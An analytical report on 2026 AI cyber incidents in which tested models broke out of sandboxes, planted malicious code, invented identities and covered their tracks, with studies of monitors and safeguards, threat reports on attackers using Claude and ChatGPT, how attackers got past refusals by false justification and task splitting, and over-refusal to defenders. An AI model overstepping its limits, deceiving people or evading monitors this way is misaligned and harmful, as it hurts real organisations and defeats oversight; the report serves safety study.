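They first tested whether Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet by showing fresh copies of the model each output from the run separately, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly identified such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

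The researchers then restarted the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package. When given extra evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88% of restarts, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of restarts, much the same as before. If the model had acted because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have made those actions less common.

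Very weak evidence was enough to keep Mythos 5 going, and only an outright statement that the machine was on the public internet changed its behaviour. When the researchers inserted a line saying so, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of restarts it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Reminders about the limits of the task also worked, but not for long. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of restarts if it came immediately before the model's next action, but in only 40% if the model took three turns in between. Anthropic calls this momentum. The drop suggests that an instruction at the start of a run could lose much of its effect over a thousand actions. However, the researchers inserted these reminders when the model was already close to doing harm, which is a harder test.

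Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission instead. Proof that the company was an established business made almost no difference. The model engaged with the company's systems in 67% of restarts with that proof and 69% without it. A notice on the company's own system that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and in nearly all of those restarts the model read without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when they asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

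The research model's decision to stop turned out to be mostly luck. Anthropic restarted the run from the moment when the model recognised a real company and let it take up to ten further actions. It backed away in only 5.5% of restarts. If every stretch of ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within a hundred actions would be:

*1 − 0.945¹⁰ ≈ 43%*

But the stretches may not be independent, and a model that has once reasoned its way into continuing may keep doing so indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which possibility is more accurate. Either way, the most encouraging fact in the July announcement came from a single run, and that run usually has the opposite outcome when repeated.

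When Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the same model could end a broken task without penalty, the model abandoned the exercise in every restart within four turns of losing its target. This result and Opus 4.6's failed attempts to quit are a good argument for giving models a working way to end a task, which takes very little effort to provide.

AI models graded most of these results, and Anthropic could not check them all by hand, so it trusts the differences between conditions more than the absolute rates. A restarted run also includes what the model had already done, which may encourage it to continue.

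Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts in Mythos 5's internal activity. The model's reasoning referred to the environment as simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced descriptions of the environment as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tool's output is sometimes made up.

### A simulated replication

Because resampling begins partway through a run, Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents and ran eight of its models through them to see how they behave from the start. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted an action as severely harmful if the model deceived a person, faked an identity, planted malicious code or broke into an outside system. In another set of tasks, drawn from ordinary software and data work, a model could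 succeed only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox in non-security work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the newest models in the table, are an improvement on Mythos 5, as Anthropic says, but they did slightly worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an unusually bad model than part of a steady trend. Progress on the sandbox tasks is clearer. In Anthropic's results, Sonnet 4.6 was more likely than Mythos 5 to try to leave its sandbox, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the most likely to do so.

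Biased reasoning does not fully explain the difference either. Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 all scored somewhat worse on average than Mythos 5 on a separate test of biased reasoning, yet they took severely harmful actions less than half as often in the hacking exercise. Mythos 5 may have been more reckless, or better able to find something harmful to do.

The rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the AI that ran the simulation was trying to provoke bad behaviour. Whenever a model took a severely harmful action, it had written, correctly, that its surroundings or the people it was dealing with were fake. A model that does harm only when it correctly recognises a test is less alarming than one that does harm regardless, but Mythos 5 had also wrongly concluded that the real internet was fake.

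Anthropic also simulated a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. None of these eight models carried it out, but a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks where cheating earned rewards did in 38% of runs. OpenAI had attributed the real intrusion to training that rewarded forbidden shortcuts, based on correlations. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence that such rewards can cause this kind of attack, at least in a simulation and in a different company's model.

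### What Mythos 5's training had left out

Mythos 5 had not received all the safety training that Anthropic had available. The company had prepared some early alignment exercises, including tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. Those tasks rewarded a model only if it accepted failure and left the obstacle alone. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these exercises and one without. The version trained without them also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions.

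The version without the exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Staff found this version much more usable, and weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them, but now calls leaving them out a mistake and thinks it probably contributed to the model's unusual misbehaviour.

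A later Anthropic experiment supports this. Anthropic took a checkpoint from midway through Mythos 5's training and trained it further with a broader set of alignment exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Of the tests any of the companies has published on safety training and these incidents, this is the closest to a controlled one, but it varied training in knowing when to stop rather than in refusing requests.

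It is less clear where the habit of treating real environments as simulated came from. Anthropic found that in about 0.025% of training episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its environment was simulated. The training environments were in fact simulated, and a model that spends most of its training in simulations could learn to assume it is in one whenever it is unsure. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded it consistently.

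### Which safeguards would have stopped the attacks

Anthropic ran the transcripts of its first three incidents through several safeguards that had not been in use at the time.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers from released models | Would have blocked | Would have blocked | Would have blocked |
| Auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run | Blocked 66% of actions | Blocked 55% of actions | Blocked 7% of actions |
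| Monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards | Would probably have missed it | Would have flagged it | Would have flagged it |

The instructions alone triggered the classifiers, before the models had done anything, so the classifiers would have stopped the legitimate test too, as with ExploitGym. Auto mode is a fairer comparison because it is meant to catch agents that go beyond what the user wants. It probably did badly on the research model because the attack looked like a normal capture-the-flag exercise, and Anthropic had instructed it to let those proceed.

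The most worrying result is that the monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated, with nobody at risk. When Anthropic showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about half. Removing the reasoning would not work in every case. The monitor caught the research model's attack only because the model wrote about the harm it had caused. A developer would have to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

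Since the incidents, Anthropic has added live monitors that end a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The monitors reliably caught this behaviour in its tests, though Anthropic built them with the incidents in mind. Anthropic also asks testing partners to check that every exercise is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the connection turns out to be open. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and the connection is open, the statement is false and gives the model a reason to think that whatever it finds is fake.

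### The UK institute's incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar incident in its own tests a few days after Anthropic began its search. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, covers 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

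AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools. It had general security monitoring but no system designed to monitor the test in real time. The models' trained refusals were probably intact, since AISI does not describe removing any and says it used "models with alignment training".

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three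 days after the first of these actions, and stopped the tests within about an hour. It found no resulting harm.

Anthropic had correctly said that the models in its own four incidents did not hide their actions or coordinate with one another. In AISI's test, however, Mythos 5 covered its tracks, and agents helped each other. A few runs can show that a model is capable of something, but they are poor evidence that it would never do it.

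AISI identifies several causes. The task was hard, and a faulty prompt in some runs led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without leaving the permitted systems. But in other runs, agents still went beyond the limits when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. AISI had also not specified how the agents could use the internet or told them to avoid deceiving people.

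Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took such actions in one of 35 runs (3%). Some later agents reused what earlier ones had left online, so the runs were not independent, which makes the difference between the two models less certain.

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations of the incident on 23 October. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe. AISI recreated the test in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.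 Results for models from other developers were similar but less pronounced.

This makes it harder to dismiss bad behaviour in a simulation by saying that the model knew it was being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models do better because of improved training or because they are more aware of being tested.

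### OpenAI's account of outside tests

On 4 August OpenAI (2026) described two incidents in tests by outside partners, one of them in a test by AISI. OpenAI adds that the prompt named the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they were not. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and put a server containing attack code on the open internet. The server did not work as intended, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

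The other incident took place at Irregular, which told OpenAI about it on 29 July. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the site and used credentials it found there. This is so similar to the Opus 4.7 incident that both may have involved the same exercise, though neither company says so.

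OpenAI specifies that the cyber classifiers were off in AISI's test. For Irregular's test, it refers only to "reduced-safeguard configurations" and does not say which model was involved or whether its trained refusals were intact, so that incident can't be used as evidence for or against refusal training.

### An authorised exercise gives refusals little to object to

The simplest explanation is that refusal training had no harmful request to act on. The user was a legitimate tester, the target was fictional, and a security company would want a model to accept the task. *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that some observers made a similar point about AISI's test, saying that evaluators should not be surprised when a model with a hacking goal hacks into real systems.

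This explanation works well for the start of each run, when a model could prevent these incidents only by turning away honest testers too. It also fits the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which treated the exercise as permission and mostly stopped when the researchers made clear that the permission did not extend to the real company.

This explanation fits the later stages less well. Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to deceive a software maintainer or to attack the security company whose database it entered. It could recognise the harm, because it had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. But it convinced itself that nobody real was involved, and so saw no reason to refuse. Biased reasoning can therefore disable trained refusals without any change to the model's weights.

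The results from ordinary software work also count against the explanation that the models misunderstood what they were authorised to do. Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of those runs, and Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, although neither had been given permission to hack anything. Something broader must be involved, probably a tendency to put finishing the task ahead of respecting the task's limits.

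### Comparing the incidents

The table also includes an incident at Meta. Scientific American reports that a testing error gave one of Meta's models internet access and that the model then exploited a flaw at another company.

| Incident | Refusal training | Other safety training | Classifiers | Monitoring | Internet access | What the model was asked to do | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
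| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | "Reduced"; method undisclosed | Unclear | Off | Reasoning monitor not running | Blocked, but agents broke out | Exploit specified flaws in practice software | Broke into production systems and copied private data |
| Mythos 5, Anthropic's test | Kept | Kept, without some alignment exercises | Off | Usual monitoring off | Open by mistake | Break into a fictional company | Published malicious software and entered a real company's database |
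| Opus 4.7, Anthropic's test | Kept | Kept | Off | Usual monitoring off | Open by mistake | Find a name in a fictional company's application | Took a real company's data and deleted an account |
| Research model, Anthropic's test | Kept | Kept | Off | Usual monitoring off | Open by mistake | Retrieve a flag from a practice target | Broke into an outside system, then stopped |
| Early Opus 4.6, Anthropic's test | Not stated; training unfinished | Not stated; training unfinished | Off | No live monitoring reported | Open by mistake | Retrieve a flag from a practice target | Tried to quit, then broke into an outside system |
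| Mythos 5, AISI's test | Probably kept | Probably kept, as above | Off | General security monitoring only | On deliberately | Attack practice networks and retrieve a flag | Tried to plant malicious code, using false identities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AISI's test | Probably kept | Probably kept | Off | General security monitoring only | On deliberately | Attack practice networks and retrieve a flag | Used another agent's access token and put attack code online |
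| OpenAI model, Irregular's test | Not stated | Not stated | Not specified | Not stated | Open by mistake | Find hidden information in a practice system | Broke into a real website |
| Meta's model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Open by mistake | Not stated | Exploited a flaw at another company |

Models with and without refusal training attacked real systems, but this doesn't show that the training made no difference, because the models and their tasks also differ between rows of the table. The Hugging Face case also involved training for persistence and hundreds of agents working together, so nobody can attribute its greater scale to reduced refusals.

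Other columns in the table hardly vary. The classifiers were off in every case where the developer or tester reported their status, so we can't tell from the table how much difference they make. The same is nearly true of monitoring. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the cases involved different failures of containment but that "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored". He may be right, but most tests that ended without incident may also have lacked live monitoring.

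The rows also cover only cases where something went wrong. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found six with an intrusion, but Anthropic does not say how many of the others had an open internet connection. Without that number, readers cannot calculate how often a model with internet access stayed within its limits. AISI's test is the exception because all its runs are known, but every agent in it had its classifiers off.

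The incidents show that leaving refusal training in place is not enough to keep a model from attacking a real organisation during a hacking exercise. They can't show how often refusals prevented an attack, because the table would not include runs in which the model declined.

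## Records of criminals and state groups using AI models for attacks

In the incidents above, the testers had legitimate aims and the models overstepped. Developers train models to refuse mainly because some users mean harm. Most public evidence about such users comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe misuse of their own services. OpenAI began publishing these reports in February 2024 and had described more than 40 networks by October 2025, including some involved in scams and propaganda as well as hacking (OpenAI, 2025).

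Threat reports describe real attackers, unlike laboratory tests, but the companies that publish them choose which cases to include. Anthropic's newest report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers December 2025 to August 2026 and presents its cases as the most notable rather than typical.

### The cases of 2026

All the hacking cases Anthropic reported involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which it offers to the general public. In one, a suspected Russian state group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries, embassies and drone manufacturers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The agents also ran much of the phishing and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. People chose the targets and refined the agents'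 standing instructions.

Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, delegated even more to AI. In one breach, they stole login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In another, they went from a single stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates used AI agents to look for unknown flaws in security products. The agents kept working while the members were away, and one line of research turned up more than a dozen possible flaws in a month.

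In the fourth case, a French-speaking activist working alone broke into at least 14 of 42 political and media organisations and their suppliers. The activist worked for a month using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a paying customer's software use a model. Account checks do little to stop this, because the accounts belong to honest customers.

Anthropic mentions no refusals in its accounts of these four cases. The models may never have refused, or Anthropic may have left out refusals that did not stop anyone. Anthropic does mention a refusal in a propaganda case, where a user in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. After Claude refused, the user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

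Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models and cites their stronger safeguards as a reason. The safeguards may explain the result, but attackers also had less opportunity, because Mythos 5 dates only from June and Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos models. The report would also not include any misuse that Anthropic's monitoring missed.

Google has described a similar shift towards agents. ITPro reports that one attacker used a coding chatbot, a simple prompt and a set of prepared instructions to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* (2026) reports that Google had not seen an attack that was autonomous from beginning to end. Anthropic describes operations that ran for hours or days with minimal supervision, but people still picked the targets and reviewed the results,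 so the two companies may be defining "autonomous" differently.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes an earlier case, in which a criminal group had an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The exploit let an attacker with a valid password skip the second step of a login. Google has high confidence that an AI model helped to find the flaw and write the exploit, because the code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score. Nobody outside the group knows which model it was, though Google does not believe it was its own model, Gemini. Google alerted the software's maker and may have prevented a mass attack.

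### How the GTG-1002 campaign worked

The best-documented case is still an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

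The attackers had built software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person entered a target, and copies of Claude then mapped its systems, looked for flaws, wrote and tested exploits, and searched stolen data for anything valuable. The copies relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. People made a few of the decisions, such as whether to move from exploring a system to attacking it, and which data to take.

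Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10% to 20% of the total effort. It does not define either measure. In its example of finding and exploiting a flaw, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. The person's share of the time would then be between:

*2 ÷ (240 + 2) ≈ 1% and 10 ÷ (60 + 10) ≈ 14%*

"Effort" must therefore include more than time spent on such steps, perhaps the planning. The percentage is also a poor guide to how dangerous an operation is. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that in several of its most serious cases, people had directed every step.

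Claude also made the attackers' work harder by exaggerating its results. It sometimes reported credentials that did not work or presented public information as an important discovery, so the attackers had to check all its claims. Anthropic regards this as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

### A model judges the request it sees

The operators of GTG-1002 had to persuade Claude to take part, so they falsely claimed to be doing defensive testing for legitimate security firms. Their software also divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked harmless on their own. The copies of Claude that did these jobs did not see the larger plan.

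Neither deception required the operators to change the model's weights. Both relied on honest security testers asking for the same scans and code. If the stated purpose is false and the visible task is ordinary, the model may have no reason to refuse. In these cases the attackers supplied the false justification, whereas Mythos 5 had reached the false conclusion on its own that its targets were not real.

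Evaluations had already shown that refusals depend heavily on the stated purpose of a request. When Irregular asked three leading models to perform the same actions for two different stated purposes, all three refused one request and complied with the other. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that China-linked groups exploited the same weakness in Gemini by telling it to act as a security expert.

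Stricter refusals would also turn away honest testers, and would do little about attacks split into separate tasks, where the evidence appears only when the tasks are viewed together. Monitoring can detect such patterns across tasks, and it ended the campaign. Anthropic writes that it detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but the group had already launched its campaign by then. At its peak the group was sending thousands of requests, at several operations per second, which no human tester could do by hand. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations.

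### Doubts about the report

Security researchers outside Anthropic criticised the report for containing no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as the addresses of attacking machines, that other organisations can search for in their own records. Without them, outsiders could not confirm the campaign or link it to a known group. Some also doubted the 80% to 90% figure, and asked how attackers had got such reliable work from a model that often refused or misled honest users.

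Anthropic's admission that Claude invented results partly answers the last objection, since the work was evidently not so steady. Anthropic's 2026 report also gives indicators for most of the hacking cases. In July 2026 Microsoft independently reported part of the Russian group's operation, in which the group took over hotel wifi systems to deliver malware.

Without relying on Anthropic's logs, other investigators have since found attackers using Claude. iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* covers an analysis of a server an attacker left exposed. The analysis showed more than 900 successful exploits in an operation that Claude Code had assisted. Trend Micro, a security company, traced another group's attack commands to an agent running on Claude.

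These cases make Anthropic's general account of 2025 much more believable, but the percentage and the attribution to China still depend on Anthropic's word. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it urges security teams in the same report to adopt AI for defence.

### What attackers did after a refusal

OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) contains the clearest record of a model refusing hackers. Russian-speaking criminals used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware that would steal passwords and give them remote control of victims' computers. ChatGPT refused their clearly malicious requests, including direct requests for exploits and for keyloggers, which record what a person types.

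The criminals then asked for code components. Much of this code had legitimate uses, and OpenAI thinks the criminals probably assembled it into malware elsewhere. OpenAI disabled the accounts and found no evidence that its models had given the group abilities it could not have obtained from public sources.

The refusals probably slowed the group's work and limited the model's help to individual parts of the malware. They may also have screened out less skilled attackers, because a person has to know how malware is built to know which parts to ask for. Many of this group's requests required deep knowledge of Windows. A novice who asked for a finished keylogger and was refused might not have known what to try next.

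That filter has become weaker because software can now divide up the work. The system behind GTG-1002 did so automatically, and Anthropic reports that publicly available attack frameworks reproduce much of its design. Several groups in Anthropic's 2026 report used such frameworks or versions of them.

Refusals are easier to find in records of influence operations, where the harm is often plain from the request. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a person associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. The purpose of such a request is clear from its wording, unlike that of a request to scan a server.

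OpenAI could often identify hackers by evidence from outside the conversation. OpenAI (2025) describes banning accounts whose activity overlapped with that of known groups apparently serving Chinese intelligence. In at least one case, the email address behind a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. A model that saw only the text of one request could not have used this evidence when deciding whether to refuse.

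OpenAI and Anthropic disagree somewhat about what attackers have gained from AI. In October 2025 OpenAI wrote that attackers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". Anthropic's cases from 2026 also rely on familiar techniques, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software, but Anthropic argues that AI now lets one person do work that used to require a team. Both could be true, since the models improved a great deal between the two reports.

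### Stripped models and services sold as unrestricted

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to deceive it, because they can train away its refusals with little loss of capability. Publicly documented attacks of this kind are rare. In none of the hacking cases above is anyone known to have removed the model's refusals.

Some malware uses open-weight models. The AI Track's *Threat Actors Manipulating AI to ‘Enhance All Stages’ of Malicious Attacks* summarises a November 2025 Google report on malware that requests new code from a model while it runs. The models included Gemini and the open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder, and the groups included one from Russia and one from North Korea. This doesn't show that anyone had removed Qwen's refusals, since a request for a short piece of code rarely looks malicious.

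OpenAI notes in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) that China's strategy for covert online campaigns emphasises open-weight Chinese models run locally, which suggests state interest in such models. But the two operations in that report used ChatGPT, and OpenAI could not determine why. Both spread propaganda, so they are only indirect evidence about hackers' choices.

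AI services that criminals sell as unrestricted often differ from what was advertised. Tom's Hardware describes a toolkit marketed as a custom AI for attacks that protected its users' privacy. Google found that it ran on commercial models, including Gemini. Its buyers were therefore paying for models that had refusal training, from companies that could monitor the traffic. Anthropic's 2026 report describes a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' Anthropic credentials.

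Criminals may prefer commercial models because they are better. Tom's Hardware concludes from Google's findings that general models still outperform those built for attack. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that marketplace prices for stolen access more than doubled in 2026, which also suggests that commercial models are better. If a free model stripped of its refusals worked as well, fewer people would pay for access that a provider can cut off. But part of the demand must be for computing power, because a stolen key lets the attacker run a large model at someone else's expense.

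I expect this preference to weaken, because the best open-weight models are only months behind and the closed ones now have stronger safeguards against hacking. An attacker who keeps losing accounts has more and more reason to accept a slightly weaker model, and might not need to remove its refusal training, since open-weight models rarely refused in the 2026 evaluations.

The policy argument about stripped models, whose refusals have been removed, depends more on developers' inability to recall them than on how often criminals have used them so far. Stripped models also appeal to cautious attackers, who can run them on private hardware without an account and without leaving a record with a provider. One proposal that follows is for developers to test how easily someone could remove a model's refusals before they release it. Another is to give companies that host open-weight models legal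 duties to prevent misuse.

The test would help only if a bad result could delay a release, and laboratory studies suggest that most current models would do badly. Duties on hosts would not cover private copies or hosts in countries that do not enforce those duties. Hosts are still a practical place to start because very large models are expensive to run.

### What the companies cannot see

The shortage of cases involving stripped models could mean that attackers seldom use them, or that nobody notices when they do. The law firm Mishcon de Reya makes this second point about Anthropic's data on 832 accounts, 67.3% of which had used AI to write malware. Anthropic can only see misuse of its own models, and more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid being watched.

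The number of published cases depends on how visible each kind of misuse is as well as on how common it is:

*ratio of reported cases = ratio of actual cases × ratio of the chances of being noticed*

Published cases can't show whether attacks with hosted models are more common than attacks with private ones, because no one has measured how likely each kind is to be noticed. If reports described 20 attacks with hosted models for every one with a private model, but an attack with a hosted model was 20 times as likely to be noticed, the two would be equally common.

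OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of malicious users who appeared to combine several models. A company might see a few innocent-looking coding questions while another model, perhaps a private one, handles the requests that the company's model would refuse. Each provider's record of refusals, though accurate, would then show only part of what the attacker did.

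*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026, including both break-ins and deepfake frauds. The reports name the model in only 119 of them. For the other 170, or 59%, outsiders can't check whether the model had been trained to refuse. Only 57 of the attacks were reported by two or more independent publishers.

The same database records AI doing attack work itself in 79 of 177 cases in 2026 (45%), compared with 13 of 80 in 2025 (16%). The rise fits what Anthropic and Google describe, but some of it may reflect changes in reporting, since investigators have become more interested in agents and better at recognising them.

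Someone who asks for malware, gets a refusal and gives up is also unlikely to appear in a threat report. The published cases therefore understate both what refusals prevent and what attackers do with private models. Forensic evidence could fill part of the gap on private models, because investigators can recover prompts from an attacker's server, or find malware that contains instructions for a model, without a provider's help.

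### Did attackers evade refusals, remove them or avoid them?

| Case, newest first | Model | What the AI did | Refusals reported | How it was found or stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspected Russian state group, 2026 report | Claude | Most stages, with people choosing targets | None | Anthropic identified and disrupted it |
| ShinyHunters affiliates, 2026 report | Claude, partly on stolen keys | Nearly all the work in one breach | None | Anthropic banned accounts and told authorities |
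| Chinese-speaking group, 2026 report | Claude | Continuous search for flaws; spying | None | Anthropic banned accounts and added monitoring |
| French-speaking activist, 2026 | Claude on stolen keys | Exploits, reconnaissance and software | None | Anthropic identified and disrupted it |
| Criminal zero-day, 2026 | Unknown; probably not Gemini | Probably helped find and exploit the flaw | Unknown | Google found the exploit and alerted the maker |
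| GTG-1002, 2025 | Claude | 80% to 90% of tactical work | Operators had to persuade it | Sustained activity triggered detection; accounts banned |
| Russian-speaking malware developers, 2025 | ChatGPT | Wrote and corrected code | Direct malicious requests refused | OpenAI disabled the accounts |

Where the model is known, attackers mostly got help from commercial models that still had their refusal training. Only the two cases from 2025 show how they got that help. In one, the attackers disguised their purpose and split up the work. In the other, the model refused the full request, and the attackers then asked for harmless-looking parts of it. The published accounts of the 2026 cases don't establish that the models refused any requests, so the attackers may not have had to evade refusals. An agent in the middle of a long technical job may seldom receive a request that looks criminal.

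Stolen keys hide an attacker's identity and delay a ban, but they don't change the model's trained refusals. The attacker still has to word requests in a way the model will accept.

The evidence for the other two routes is much weaker. Refusal training is easy to remove in the laboratory, but the published cases almost never involve its removal, and at least one product sold as unrestricted ran on a commercial model. These cases cover attackers who were caught, mostly on services that keep logs, so attackers who escaped detection may have made different choices.

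## What refusals cost defenders, and what replaces them in trusted access

Attackers and defenders can both try to get around a refusal by disguising the request, splitting it up or switching to another model, but defenders may have to do so while responding to an attack. Defenders also work with material that looks malicious and often is, such as captured malware, stolen passwords and the commands an intruder typed. In August 2026 Axios reported that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI and Anthropic now let vetted defenders use models with fewer restrictions, and rely more on checking and monitoring the customer.

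### Refusals in a student competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, is the most detailed measurement of the problem. It covers 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The researchers count every refusal as a mistake because all the requests came from defenders in an authorised contest.

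The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B, all from 2024. Together they refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. They most often refused when students asked for help with closing off a system's weaknesses in advance, known as hardening (43.8%), or with analysing malware (34.3%). They refused 18.9% of requests about responding to an intrusion and none about analysing logs.

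The language models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. The first group may also have asked for riskier things, because the researchers sorted the requests by keyword instead of writing matched pairs, although they call the two groups equivalent in meaning. A statistical model that used the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing. One that used only the presence of attack vocabulary or a claim of authorisation scored 0.57. The language models seem to have refused requests that resembled harmful ones, as a defender's requests often do.

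Models refused students more often when they stated their authorisation. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned being on the defending team or in a sanctioned competition, compared with 11.6% of the others. When the researchers reworded refused requests to leave the claim out, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This suggests that the claim itself caused some of the refusals, perhaps because attackers often make false ones. But if the researchers retried only the requests that a model had refused, part of the fall could be chance, since a model that refuses once may answer on a second try.

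The models refused 50% of requests that combined attack vocabulary with a claim of authorisation. This is the study's most striking figure but also its least reliable, because it depends on roughly five refusals. The published percentages imply that about 120 requests contained attack vocabulary and that only about ten of those also claimed authorisation.

Newer models probably do better. Mythos 5.1 helped with nearly all benign or dual-use requests in Anthropic's own test. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones, although that result covers all kinds of requests, not just cyber ones.

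Campbell and colleagues expect refusals to cause more trouble as defenders hand work to AI agents. A student who is refused can rephrase the request or do the job by hand, but an agent may skip the step and report that it has finished, leaving the system exposed. An agent's standing instructions are also likely to include a claim of authorisation, and requests with such claims were refused more often in the competition. The study covered only single requests from people, so this is a prediction.

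### Hugging Face's responders

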